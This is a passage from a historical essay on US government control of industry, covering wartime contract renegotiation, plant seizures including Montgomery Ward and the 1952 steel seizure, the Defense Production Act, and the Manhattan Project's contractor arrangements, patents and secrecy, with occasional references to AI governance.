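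Under the system that developed, a price adjustment board usually reviewed all of a company's war business for a year, after the costs were known. If it found the profit excessive, the company had to refund the excess or lower its future prices. The boards had wide discretion and considered efficiency, risk and how much of the capital came from the government. In *Renegotiation of Contracts* (1942), a Senate Finance Committee hearing on the new law, officials acknowledged that the law's general wording had left them to settle many practical questions themselves. In July 1943 Congress extended renegotiation to contracts with the Defense Plant Corporation.

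Some owners objected to the whole procedure. *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* (2010), an article by Wilson, opens with James Lincoln, the owner of Lincoln Electric in Cleveland, meeting navy officials in September 1943 to discuss his company's earnings. Lincoln reasonably complained that a firm could sign a contract, meet its terms and still not know how much it would be allowed to keep. In 1948 the Supreme Court upheld the law.

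The boards identified more than $10 billion in excessive profits, but the Treasury gained much less, because it would have collected most of that money in tax anyway. A company that had already paid 70 percent tax on $1 million of excessive profit owed only another $300,000. Even so, renegotiation let the government correct a bad price without stopping production to argue about it, which it had been unable to do in its dispute with DuPont in 1917.

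### The antitrust truce and the rubber patents

Thurman Arnold, who ran the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, was prosecuting some of the companies that the armed forces needed most. The War and Navy Departments complained that these cases interfered with production. On 20 March 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt approved an arrangement that let the two departments ask for investigations and trials to be postponed.

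O'Keefe's *How Will National Security Considerations Affect Antitrust Decisions in AI?* quotes two counts of the cases affected by the moratorium. The journalist I. F. Stone listed 21, including five against DuPont and two against General Electric, while a lawyer who later joined the division recalled about 25. Stone blamed the businessmen and corporate lawyers in the war agencies, whom he accused of protecting former clients and friends. The companies' executives and engineers were also busy with war work, so the military had a practical reason for delay whatever its officials' motives. The moratorium ended in June 1945. Congress had suspended the time limits for prosecution, and the government brought many cases after the war. Arnold had left the division in 1943, after the administration blocked his attempt to prosecute railroads for fixing prices.

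The main exception was synthetic rubber. In the 1920s Standard Oil of New Jersey and the German chemical company I.G. Farben had agreed to keep out of each other's businesses. Standard later gave I.G. the technique for making one synthetic rubber, butyl, and asked in return for the technique for making another, buna, but the German government would not let I.G. provide it. I.G. transferred its American buna patents to a company it owned jointly with Standard, but did not supply the practical instructions for using them.

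Japan's advance in Southeast Asia then cut the United States off from most of its natural rubber. Arnold pursued Standard with the support of several senators, and Roosevelt let the case proceed as part of the compromise that suspended the others. Standard protested that a trial would disrupt its war work but soon accepted a consent decree. The decree ended the American companies' ties with I.G. and required them during the war to license the rubber patents without royalties to anyone who asked. Ten defendants pleaded guilty to criminal charges and paid fines of $5,000 each.

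American output of synthetic rubber rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. O'Keefe quotes a history of cartels that attributes this growth to the end of the restrictions. The decree removed a legal obstacle, but it did not provide the German instructions that Standard had never received. American oil, chemical and tyre companies worked out how to run the rubber plants. The government spent about $700 million on those plants, and the open patents would have helped less without that spending.

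### When the government seized a plant

Under section 9 of the 1940 conscription act, the president could place a compulsory order with a manufacturer and take over its plant if it refused. The Smith–Connally Act of June 1943 extended this power to plants, mines and other facilities where a labour dispute threatened war production. Before then, Roosevelt often relied on his general constitutional powers to seize strikebound plants.

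Labour disputes caused most seizures. Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, count more than four dozen during the war. Employers caused some of these disputes and unions caused others. The National War Labor Board could decide wages and union rights but had no power to enforce its decisions, so the government used seizures to enforce them.

Companies rarely refused outright to supply the government. One that did was Lord Manufacturing, an aircraft parts maker in Erie, Pennsylvania. In September 1944 the War and Navy Departments fixed the prices of its war materials. According to Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9493* (1944), the company changed its terms to earn more and refused to deliver at the fixed prices. The navy took over its plant in October.

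*The Army and Industrial Manpower*, an official history, shows how differently the army's seizures could turn out:

| Seized property | Cause | Who ran it | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Associates, aircraft parts, October 1941 | Managers defied federal labour boards and workers struck | The army, then a new company president | December 1941 |
| S. A. Woods, shells and woodworking machinery, August 1942 | Managers rejected a War Labor Board order | The army, then another company under contract | August 1945 |
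| Salem leather tanneries, November 1943 | A breakaway union struck | The army, with the owners' cooperation | December 1943 |
| Montgomery Ward, mail-order goods and shops, December 1944 | Managers rejected War Labor Board terms | The army, which dismissed senior managers | October 1945 |

In most seizures the existing managers cooperated and ran the business as the government's agents. Roosevelt's *Executive Order 9496* (1944), which covered eight companies around Toledo, Ohio, required the army to leave managers in charge as far as possible and to return each plant within 60 days of restoring normal output. Army officers usually focused on keeping work going under the existing employment terms, or under new ones that the War Labor Board had ordered. They tried to stay out of wage negotiations, because the company and the union would have to work under any agreement after the army left.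 They sometimes insisted on approving serious punishments of workers, since managers could use the seizure as cover to get rid of strikers.

Replacing managers had mixed results. At Air Associates, the War Department pressed the directors to remove the old managers, and the company then reached an agreement with the union. Three months after the army left, production was behind schedule again, and it improved only when the old managers regained control. At S. A. Woods, the owners controlled the company's shares and would not cooperate, so the army hired the Murray Company of Texas to run the works, a method it never used again.

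The army kept the Woods works long after it could buy shells more cheaply elsewhere. The lumber industry needed woodworking machines, but these were less profitable than shells, and Murray did not want to make them unless it also kept the shell contracts. The War Department therefore continued to order shells it did not need, partly to avoid closing a plant it had seized to support the government's labour policy.

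### Montgomery Ward

Montgomery Ward handled about two-fifths of American mail-order business. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, hated unions and Roosevelt's New Deal. The War Labor Board wanted the company to accept "maintenance of membership", under which union members had to stay in the union for the length of the contract. Avery complied in 1942 after a personal order from the president, but refused to renew the agreement a year later. Workers in Chicago went on strike in April 1944.

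Avery's lawyers argued that a retailer was not doing war work. Yet the company had claimed to be essential to the war effort when it asked for tens of thousands of priority ratings for scarce materials. Attorney General Francis Biddle advised Roosevelt that he could seize the company under both the Smith–Connally Act and his constitutional powers. Stimson objected to using soldiers as shop clerks, so the Department of Commerce took charge, with troops in support. When Avery refused to leave his office, two soldiers carried him out of the building, and newspapers across the country printed a photograph of it.

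About 60 percent of Americans polled by Gallup called the seizure a mistake. Avery could still manage much of the business by telephone. The government held a union election and withdrew within two weeks. The union won, but Avery still did not accept its terms.

In December Roosevelt ordered the army to seize the company's properties in nine cities. This time officers took its records, dismissed store managers and strictly enforced their orders. A federal judge ruled the seizure illegal but left the army in possession during the appeal. In June 1945 an appeals court ruled for the government, holding that "production" included handling and transporting goods. The army put most of the union's demands into effect before it returned the business in October. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case as moot, so it never decided whether Biddle was right about the president's constitutional powers.

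Avery lost control of his company for nearly ten months, but his resistance delayed the terms he disliked for more than a year and made imposing them politically damaging for the government.

### Brewster Aeronautical

Brewster Aeronautical built aircraft for the navy in New York and Pennsylvania and was badly behind schedule. The navy seized its plants in April 1942. Time reported that Brewster was the fifth American company the government had taken over since the war began in Europe, and that the other four seizures had all involved labour disputes. A naval officer took charge, the company got new managers, and Roosevelt ordered the plants' return on 20 May.

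Seizing Brewster removed its managers but did not make it efficient. The navy persuaded Henry Kaiser, who had become famous for building cargo ships quickly, to run the company without pay, but he resigned after about a year. Time's *Again, Brewster* reported that the company was about to get its sixth management in two years and had completed only a third of its order for Corsair fighters. Vought, which had designed the Corsair, and Goodyear were also building the aircraft, so the navy was able to cancel Brewster's contract in 1944, which was a better remedy than possessing its factories.

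### The Defense Production Act

Most of Roosevelt's wartime powers over industry expired soon after the war. In September 1950, three months after the Korean War began, Congress created a new set by passing the Defense Production Act. The most important are the powers to give some orders priority over others and to allocate materials.

During the Second World War, officials gave orders ratings such as A-1-a, and suppliers had to fill the higher-rated ones first. But a buyer with a high rating could still find no copper left when its turn came. In 1943 the War Production Board introduced the Controlled Materials Plan, under which it compared total supplies of steel, copper and aluminium with planned production and divided the metal among users. Losman and colleagues judge that the plan solved most materials problems by the end of that year. The government revived it in 1951.

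The 1950 Act kept these powers separate from the power to take property:

| Power | What the government could require | What the firm kept |
|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Acceptance of a contract and delivery ahead of other customers | Ownership, management and payment for the goods |
| Allocation | Limits on who could use a material, service or facility, and for what | Ownership and management, but less choice of products or customers |
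| Requisition or condemnation, until 1953 | Transfer of equipment, supplies or property | Compensation |

Seizing a whole plant because its owner refused a compulsory order came under a different law, the Selective Service Act of 1948.

Under the current regulations, a supplier may refuse a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular prices and terms, or if the order is for something it does not supply. A supplier that cannot meet the delivery date must offer the earliest date it can. It may not charge more because an order has priority, and deliberately violating the rules is a crime. These rules are easier to apply to goods a company already sells than to a product it would have to redesign or a service it has never offered. This problem arose again in 2026, when the government threatened to use the Act against an AI company.

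The Act protects a company from damages when it breaks another contract to comply with an order. Ward nevertheless called the extent of a firm's liability to its other customers an open question.

### The steel seizure

Late in 1951 the steelworkers' union and the steel companies failed to agree on new contracts. The union planned to strike on 31 December, but Truman referred the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board and the workers stayed on the job. The board recommended a wage increase, but the companies would not accept it without a much larger rise in steel prices than the government would allow. The union then called a national strike for 9 April 1952.

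A few hours before a steelworkers' strike was due to begin, Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running the mills as managers for the United States, and the companies could still pay dividends. But Sawyer could now set wages, so the owners might have had to pay for a settlement they had rejected.

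Truman's seizure order cited the Constitution and laws of the United States only in general terms, and his lawyers did not rely on the Defense Production Act in court. The seizure is nevertheless often described as a use of the Act, and Ward calls it the most famous one. According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the lawyers explained that the Act's procedure for taking property was "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis. They argued instead that the president had inherent power to prevent a national catastrophe. Waxman and Weitzman found that the lawyers copied much of this argument almost word for word from the government's Montgomery Ward briefs.

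Truman could also have asked a court to delay the strike for up to 80 days under the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947. Congress had considered adding a power of seizure to that law but rejected it, by more than three to one in the House.

A district judge ruled against the government on 30 April, but an appeals court let the seizure continue while the Supreme Court considered the case. On 2 June the Court ruled against Truman, six to three. Black wrote the main opinion, as he had in the Bethlehem case ten years earlier. He held that the president needed authority from a statute or the Constitution, and that neither authorised the seizure. Congress could have authorised it, but a president could not order it alone, even to supply an army in the field.

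Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result, but thought that a president's power varied with what Congress had done. His opinion described three situations:

1. When Congress has authorised an action, the president's power is at its greatest. A seizure under a statute would therefore be very hard to challenge.
2. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in a "zone of twilight". The result may depend more on events than on legal theory.
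3. When the president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress, his power is at its "lowest ebb". He can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives him and that Congress cannot override.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group because Congress had already provided several methods for taking property to obtain supplies or for stopping a national strike, and Truman had used none of them. Jackson also worried that a president could send troops abroad and then use their needs to justify taking control of industry at home.

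The dissenters, led by Chief Justice Fred Vinson, thought that the emergency and earlier presidents' actions justified the seizure. Justice Felix Frankfurter, who voted with the majority, examined Roosevelt's twelve seizures before the Smith–Connally Act. He found that three had support in existing law and six others came after Congress had declared war, which it never did in Korea. That left three comparable cases, all between June and December 1941.

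The majority was less united than the vote suggests. Fisher's article *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* points out that only Black and William Douglas insisted on specific authority for every such seizure. Jackson's more flexible approach later became the usual starting point for disputes over presidential power.

The steelworkers walked out after the ruling, and the strike lasted 53 days. In July the steel companies agreed to a wage increase, and the government let them raise prices by $5.20 a ton. The companies had asked for about $12, and officials had offered about $4.50 that spring.

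## The Manhattan Project and its contractors, 1942–1947

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, needed an industry that did not exist. In 1942 no company had a business in plutonium or enriched uranium, so the Army acquired the land, paid for the plants, owned what they produced and hired private firms to design, build and run them. By the end of 1945 it had spent about $1.9 billion. Truman lost the steel case because he had taken over existing businesses without authority from Congress, a problem the Manhattan Project hardly raised. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) notes that the project has since become a model for proposals in other fields, including AI.

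The companies gave up little under this arrangement, far less than the scientists who had started the work. In 1940 the scientists were still deciding among themselves what to study and publish, but by the summer of 1945 they could only send their views to officials who were free to ignore them.

### How Groves hired DuPont

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 is a rare form of uranium that had to be separated from the ordinary kind. Plutonium was a new element, made by exposing uranium to neutrons in a nuclear reactor, then called a pile. The physicist Arthur Compton led the plutonium work at the University of Chicago's Metallurgical Laboratory. By September 1943 scientists had made about four-millionths of a pound of plutonium, and the Army wanted a plant that could make about a pound a day.

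Those figures come from *1943 Memorandum Construction* (1943), a statement of the plant's history and dangers written for the government, DuPont and the university to sign. It shows how little the Army told DuPont at first. In August and September 1942 the company lent chemical engineers to Chicago for military work without being told what the work was. On 3 October it signed a contract to help design a recovery plant without knowing what the plant would recover.

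Brigadier General Leslie Groves, an Army engineer, took charge of the project in September 1942. He wanted DuPont to handle the whole plutonium effort because it designed, built and ran its own factories, whereas most chemical companies hired others for part of the work. According to *DuPont Company*, a history published by the Energy Department's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, he told the company's executives on 31 October that no other company could do the job and that the war might depend on their answer. In an ordinary negotiation, telling the seller that there was no alternative would have weakened the buyer's position.

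DuPont did not want the work. It knew nothing about nuclear physics and was already short of technical staff. After sending a team to Chicago, it reported no fatal obstacle but thought regular production in 1945 was unlikely. It also asked the government to compare plutonium with the other routes to a bomb first. The government appointed a committee of five, including three DuPont employees. *Making the Invisible Engineer Visible* (Johnston, 2011) uses the project diary of Crawford Greenewalt, a DuPont manager, to show that the company's engineers had more faith in one of the uranium methods. On 2 December Compton took Greenewalt to watch Enrico Fermi's experimental pile sustain the first nuclear chain reaction, which Greenewalt found thrilling. DuPont signed a preliminary contract on 21 December.

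DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, wanted no profit, no patents and no place in the atomic weapons business after the war. The company had spent years living down the "merchants of death" charge over its First World War contracts. The law required a fee, so the parties set it at one dollar. In return, the government paid all costs and protected DuPont against any loss or liability. Kenneth Nichols, the Army colonel who managed the project under Groves, recalled in an interview that DuPont had questioned whether the Army had the authority to grant these terms. The interview is listed in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Corporate Involvement in the Manhattan Project*.

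This protection was worth far more than a normal fee. A fee of even 1 percent of government spending at the plutonium site would have brought DuPont nearly $4 million, but one accident there could have ruined the company. According to the memorandum, if the cooling water failed and the safety devices did not work, the water would begin to boil within three seconds. The uranium might then burn and spread radioactive smoke over an area that would have to be evacuated. Carpenter later called the conceivable losses "appalling" in an interview quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

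Accounts differ on when the government paid DuPont the dollar. In a memoir extract quoted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example of the luminous watch-dial*, Groves wrote that DuPont received it soon after Japan's defeat and that auditors then asked for 33 cents back because the contract had not run its full term. Time's *How to Make a Buck* reported in 1950 that the government had paid it only the month before.

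### The other contracts

The Army's other main sites were also government-owned and contractor-operated, but most of the companies accepted ordinary fees:

| Contractor | Site and job | Payment beyond costs | Government spending on the site to the end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | Designed, built and ran the reactors and plutonium plants at Hanford, Washington | $1 | $390 million |
| Kellex | Designed the K-25 gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee | A fee left for later negotiation | $512 million |
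| Union Carbide | Ran K-25 | $75,000 a month at first | Included in the figure for K-25 |
| Tennessee Eastman | Ran the Y-12 electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge | $22,500 a month, plus $7,500 for each of the first seven "racetracks" and $4,000 for each one after that | $478 million |
| University of California | Employed the staff and bought supplies for the Los Alamos bomb laboratory in New Mexico | Overheads, but no profit | $74 million |

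Gaseous diffusion turns uranium into a gas and pumps it through barriers full of microscopic holes. Molecules containing uranium-235 are slightly lighter and pass through slightly faster, so repeating the process thousands of times gradually separates them from the heavier ones. M. W. Kellogg, an engineering company, set up Kellex to design the plant, known as K-25, but did not guarantee that it would work. Union Carbide's starting fee was $900,000 a year, less than 0.2 percent of what the government spent on K-25.

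The electromagnetic method bends a beam of charged uranium atoms in a magnetic field. The lighter atoms curve more sharply and land in a separate collector. Engineers arranged the tanks in large ovals called racetracks. Copper was scarce, so the Treasury lent the Army silver to wind the magnets. Tennessee Eastman, part of the Kodak photographic company, would have earned $83,000 a month for running nine racetracks. Its fee depended on how much equipment it operated, so the fee did not rise with costs or directly with uranium output.

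Groves's deadlines did not guarantee that equipment would be ready on time. In January 1943, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history on the website Atomic Archive, he stunned the Y-12 contractors by demanding the first racetrack by 1 July. It started up four months late, in November, and the Army soon had to send its faulty magnets back for rebuilding.

The University of California had the least say of these contractors. Its secretary, Robert Underhill, negotiated the contract without knowing what the laboratory would make. The university paid salaries and placed orders, while Groves and the laboratory's director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, made the important decisions. But the arrangement lasted, and *Manhattan District History, Project Y, The Los Alamos Project* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the laboratory's wartime history, still carried the Army's old contract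 number when it was published.

Suppliers further down the chain could have even less choice. The reactors needed about 2,000 aluminium tubes, each about 50 feet long. The only machine in the world that could draw them belonged to the Aluminum Company of America, which was using it to make aircraft wing spars. Bankoff (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, recalled that three academics from Chicago arrived with a federal directive to stop that work and make their tubes instead. The company took some convincing but complied.

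### Who owned the inventions

In the summer of 1942 President Roosevelt ordered officials to control the project through patents as far as they could. The standard clause of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency that ran wartime science, had let contractors patent their inventions and give the government a licence for defence uses. Officials renegotiated these contracts, with effect from their original dates, so that a government officer decided who owned each invention.

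The Army's own history of the subject, by the Manhattan District (1946), sets out how the terms varied with the work:

| Kind of contract | Who decided on ownership | What the contractor kept by right |
|---|---|---|
| Standard goods | No transfer required | Its ordinary manufacturing inventions |
| Production with some development | A government officer | At least the sole licence for uses outside the project |
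| Production with substantial research | A government officer | At least a non-exclusive licence for uses outside the project |
| Research | A government officer | Nothing, though the officer could grant a licence |
| DuPont at Hanford | The government | Nothing, at DuPont's own insistence |

The state took the rights to an invention's atomic uses and often left the firm some of the rights to its other uses. An improved pump or instrument might be valuable in an ordinary chemical plant, so keeping those rights gave a company a reason to contribute its existing skill.

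In three contracts, General Electric asked to keep ownership of inventions that were not important to the project and give the government a licence to them. It later accepted the standard clauses in those contracts, but the Army still used General Electric's version for some of its production work. Several local Army engineers also put that version into other companies' contracts because they thought it had become standard.

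DuPont refused even to be responsible for reporting inventions. Before one of its employees signed a patent application, the company wanted a University of Chicago representative to confirm that the idea had not come from Chicago. By the end of 1946, the project's patent staff were administering 2,424 contracts and had recorded about 5,600 inventions.

Scientists who had made discoveries before the government began paying them were in a weaker position. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist at Chicago, had worked out much of the theory of the chain reaction and had designed the first reactor with Fermi. He argued with the Army over his rights for most of 1943, and in December he accepted about $15,400 for his early inventions.

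### From the research office to the Army

Szilard had also helped to start the secrecy that later constrained him. Early in 1940, when scientists still decided for themselves what to keep secret and from whom, he withheld a paper so that Germany could not use it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) repeats the view that the most important result the physicists withheld was a measurement of carbon showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, but could not obtain enough of it.

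They lost that power gradually, and other scientists helped take it away. In October 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer who ran the civilian research office, briefed Roosevelt on the bomb. Roosevelt reserved policy questions for a small group: himself, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, General George Marshall, Bush and the chemist James Conant. None of the physicists doing the research belonged to it. In June 1942 Roosevelt approved Bush's plan to give construction to the Army, which could manage huge building contracts and hide their cost.

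From September, Groves answered to a Military Policy Committee of Bush (with Conant as his deputy), an Army general and an admiral. According to the encyclopedia article *S-1 Executive Committee*, the Army then took over most of the research contracts as they lapsed, and most of the production contracts on 31 March 1943. The scientists' own committee became inactive, although nobody formally abolished it.

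Groves divided the work into compartments, so people learned only what they needed for their jobs. At Hanford, engineers knew what to do but not why, while draftsmen and construction workers knew nothing about the plant's purpose. *1943 Memorandum Construction* records the parties' agreement that extreme secrecy had already harmed the speed and quality of the work. Compartments also made it hard for scientists at different sites to form a common view of how the government should use the bomb.

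Los Alamos was a partial exception. Groves and Conant first planned to put its scientists in uniform. Several physicists Oppenheimer was eager to recruit, including Robert Bacher and Isidor Rabi, objected, so the Army postponed the plan and never carried it out. Oppenheimer also insisted on open technical discussion within the laboratory. The Army conceded both points because in early 1943 it had no other way to design a bomb.

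### Chicago, DuPont and the extra tubes

The Chicago scientists thought they could build the plutonium plant themselves. In a passage of his memoir quoted by Isegoria, Groves recalled that several of them asked for only 50 to 100 junior engineers and draftsmen. He called this absurd, because the construction force eventually reached 45,000. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of those workers poured concrete and laid pipe rather than designing the plant. But the scientists had also offered to manage the construction, and they had no experience with projects like it.

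DuPont's engineers were alarmed by what they found at Chicago. Johnston describes a plan for an early pile. Operators would run it for a month, let it cool and then take it apart by remote control, cutting away its metal jacket with a circular saw and lifting the radioactive blocks with suction cups. Greenewalt became DuPont's link with the laboratory. He wrote in his diary that he could not boss the physicists and would have to rely on "diplomacy and pleading". But he also believed that DuPont had to "infiltrate pile design", even though it was not welcome.

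With support from Groves and Compton, DuPont moved the pilot plant from the Chicago area to Tennessee, partly because an accident near a large city would have been disastrous. The scientists planning the plant threatened to resign. So did Szilard and Eugene Wigner, the physicist in charge of reactor theory, who thought DuPont was too slow and too diversified to do the job well. Groves had little patience with Szilard. In October 1942 he had drafted a letter asking the attorney general to intern Szilard as an enemy alien, but Stimson refused to sign it.

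The memorandum describes DuPont sharing control with Chicago and the Army, although OSTI states that the company insisted on complete control from the start. Chicago supplied the scientific data and had to agree to every major technical decision before DuPont acted on it. The Army made the final decisions, including the one to build three reactors at Hanford instead of the four first planned. The basic design was largely Wigner's. DuPont first favoured cooling with helium but later accepted water, which Wigner's group had proposed.

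DuPont could still insist on its own safety margins. The memorandum of September 1943 describes a reactor with 1,500 tubes for uranium fuel and warns that by-products might build up and "poison" the reaction by absorbing the neutrons needed to keep it going. *John Archibald Wheeler* (2019), a biographical memoir, reports that Wheeler, a physicist whom Compton had assigned to work with DuPont, urged a conservative design for this reason. DuPont enlarged the design to 2,004 tubes before construction was far along.

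The first Hanford reactor started up on 26 September 1944. Within hours its power began to fall, and it shut itself down. Some hours later the reaction could start again, only to fade once more. The cause was xenon-135. When uranium atoms split, some of the fragments turn into iodine-135, and half of that turns into xenon-135 in under seven hours, which is why the trouble took time to appear. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons exceptionally well. It disappears in two ways, either by decaying, with a half-life of about nine hours, or by absorbing a neutron and becoming a harmless form of xenon. Once its production and loss are in balance, its effect depends on the reactor's power:

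neutrons lost to xenon, as a share of the maximum = σφ ÷ (λ + σφ)

Here φ is the neutron flux, the number of neutrons crossing each square centimetre per second, σ measures how readily xenon-135 captures a neutron, and λ is the isotope's decay rate. With modern values, the loss reaches half its maximum at a flux of about 8 trillion. At a tenth of that flux it is 9 percent of the maximum, and at ten times it is 91 percent. The earlier piles had run at much lower power, so the effect had been too small to notice.

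The remedy was to add fuel. According to Bankoff, the reactor reached a steady power with about 1,950 tubes in use, so nearly all the extra capacity was needed. The change still took time. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactors, reports that the first reactor reached full power only in February 1945. The other two started in December 1944 and February 1945 with all their tubes filled.

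People who worked on the reactor disagreed about who deserved the credit:

| Account | Where the extra tubes came from |
|---|---|
| Bankoff, who worked on the reactor | Hood Worthington of DuPont ordered a one-third margin, as chemical engineers normally did |
| Alvin Weinberg, one of Wigner's assistants | Fermi first suggested 2,004 tubes and George Graves of DuPont made the decision |
| Graves | He and Greenewalt insisted on a 10 percent margin in the reactor's "driving power" after Chicago asked for a late change |
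| Dale Babcock of DuPont | He and Graves warned that the smaller reactor would probably fall short of full power |

Weinberg (2004), in *Notes on Hanford Reactor Start-Up*, added that the 1,500-tube design was not careless. Compton had told Wigner to manage with 200 tons of uranium, which was scarce in 1942, and much more was available by the time DuPont enlarged the reactor. In *George Graves's Interview*, recorded in 1986 and published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, Graves said there was "some mythology" about the tubes. Babcock recalled, in an account also published by the museum, that the shield blocks were about to leave for Hanford when DuPont made the change.

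All four accounts attribute the decision to DuPont's engineers, although the fear of poisoning came from the physicists. None of these people had predicted xenon-135 specifically. Bankoff thought that without the margin the reactor might have been useless and an invasion of Japan probably necessary. That seems too strong, because lower power would have reduced the poisoning and the reactor could probably still have made some plutonium, though much more slowly. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima also used uranium from Oak Ridge, not plutonium. But the plutonium bombs of July and August 1945 would almost certainly have come later.

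Weinberg reported that Wigner offered a kind of apology in his memoirs for having doubted DuPont's motives. The scientists' relations with DuPont improved, but they did not regain their old standing. In March 1944 the laboratory's director, Samuel Allison, told DuPont that few of his physicists would join its payroll at Hanford. They thought physicists should have a prominent place in developing their own discovery, and they feared for their academic careers. Allison proposed lending them to DuPont instead.

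### The decision to use the bomb

By the spring of 1945 the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its urgent work. Its scientists had time to think about how the bomb would affect world politics, but the project no longer depended on them. Szilard tried to see the new president, Harry Truman, in May, but the White House sent him to James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, who was unimpressed.

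Stimson had just set up the Interim Committee, which he chaired, to advise on atomic policy. Its other members included Byrnes, Bush, Conant, the physicist Karl Compton and officials from the navy and the State Department. Oppenheimer, Fermi, Arthur Compton and Ernest Lawrence, who had invented the electromagnetic method, formed a scientific panel to advise the committee. Scientists could therefore still advise on policy, but only if Stimson had chosen them.

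The contractors also had access to policymakers. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee met Carpenter of DuPont and executives from Union Carbide, Tennessee Eastman and the electrical manufacturer Westinghouse. It mainly wanted to know how long the Soviet Union would need to build similar plants. Carpenter thought a plant like Hanford would take at least four or five years, even if the Soviets had the basic plans. The Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb in August 1949, a little over four years after the meeting. Also on 1 June, the committee recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning, on a war plant surrounded by workers' homes.

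At Chicago, a committee under the German-born physicist James Franck completed a report on 11 June 1945. Its members included Szilard and the chemist Glenn Seaborg. The committee argued that the United States could not keep its lead in atomic weapons for long, because other countries had capable scientists and could find uranium. It warned that a surprise attack with the bomb would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. It proposed showing the bomb to representatives of many countries in a desert or on a barren island before any military use.

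Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Stimson, so he left it with Stimson's staff. Compton attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives that a quick end to the war would save. On 16 June the scientific panel replied that it could suggest no demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. A demonstration bomb might fail, and Japan's leaders might not be impressed by an explosion in an empty place. The panel also said that scientists had no special competence in political and military questions. The Interim Committee kept to its recommendation, though Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy, later dissented and asked for a warning to Japan.

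Szilard then organized a petition. The final version, dated 17 July and signed by 70 people at Chicago, asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Oppenheimer would not let an earlier version circulate at Los Alamos. Szilard sent the petition through official channels, via Compton and Nichols, and it reached Stimson's office on 1 August, after the order to begin atomic attacks had gone out on 25 July. Truman was still abroad and almost certainly never saw the petition.

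Faster delivery probably would not have changed much. Truman, Stimson and Marshall had assumed for months that the United States would use the bomb if it worked. The scientists were also divided. In a July poll of 150 people at the Chicago laboratory, 15 percent wanted the most effective military use and 46 percent wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by another chance to surrender. Another 26 percent wanted a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers present. The most popular option was ambiguous. It could mean an attack on a sparsely populated target or simply the first use of the bomb in war. Compton read the result as support for using the bomb.

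### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The scientists had more success after the war, when they could speak in public. In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill for a part-time commission, with posts open to serving officers and heavy penalties for security breaches. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence supported it at first, but many younger scientists opposed it and formed a federation to lobby Congress and the press. Truman withdrew his support, and Congress turned to a bill from Senator Brien McMahon for a full-time civilian commission. Truman signed the amended version on 1 August 1946, and the Atomic Energy Commission took over from the Army on 1 January 1947.

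The Act made much of the Army's wartime system permanent:

| Subject | Rule under the 1946 Act |
|---|---|
| Fissile material | The commission owned all of it and compensated anyone who had to give it up |
| Plants that made it | State ownership, with small research facilities excepted |
| Information | "Restricted data" was secret unless the commission released it |
| Patents on weapons and on making fissile material | None allowed, and existing ones revoked with compensation |
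| Other atomic patents | The commission could require the owner to license them for a reasonable royalty |
| Operation of state plants | The commission could run them itself or hire contractors |

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, restricted data covered the design of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material and its use to generate power. As the Act is usually read, information in these fields was secret from the moment someone thought of it, even in a private laboratory with no government contract, whereas ordinary official secrecy begins when someone classifies a document. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". Mark and Scher suggest that this secrecy may have helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but its effect is hard to separate from that of state control over fissile material. Soviet agents had also obtained important designs before Congress passed the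 Act.

Civilian control brought some scientists back into government. Bacher became one of the five commissioners, and Oppenheimer chaired the commission's main advisory committee. These posts restored their influence, but the government could still overrule them. In October 1949 the committee opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, and in January 1950 Truman ordered work on it anyway.

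Contractors continued to run the plants, though some were replaced. In September 1945 DuPont asked Groves to find another company to run Hanford and promised to stay until October 1946. Groves called its departure "most unfortunate from the government's standpoint", and Robert Patterson, who had succeeded Stimson, asked Carpenter to reconsider. Carpenter declined, and the government released the company. General Electric took over Hanford and in return got a government-financed atomic laboratory near its headquarters in Schenectady, New York. Tennessee Eastman left Y-12 in 1947, and Union Carbide, which already ran the diffusion plant, took it over.

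In 1950 the commission asked DuPont to build new reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. Greenewalt, by then the company's president, wanted full responsibility for designing and building them, as well as a letter from Truman confirming that the work was vital to national security. DuPont again accepted a one-dollar fee, full payment of its costs and no patents. It ran the plant until 1989. DuPont had influence largely because it could refuse the work, which it did not need, and the government could find few other companies with its experience.

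The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 reopened part of the field to private industry. Companies could own and run reactors with a licence and could patent inventions for civilian atomic power, though the commission could make them share important patents for a limited time. The state still owned the fissile material until a 1964 law allowed private ownership. Electricity companies also feared the kind of accident that had worried DuPont, and many would not build reactors until 1957, when Congress limited their liability and promised up to $500 million of public money per accident on top of private insurance.

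## The Bell System and Bell Labs as a regulated monopoly, 1913–1984

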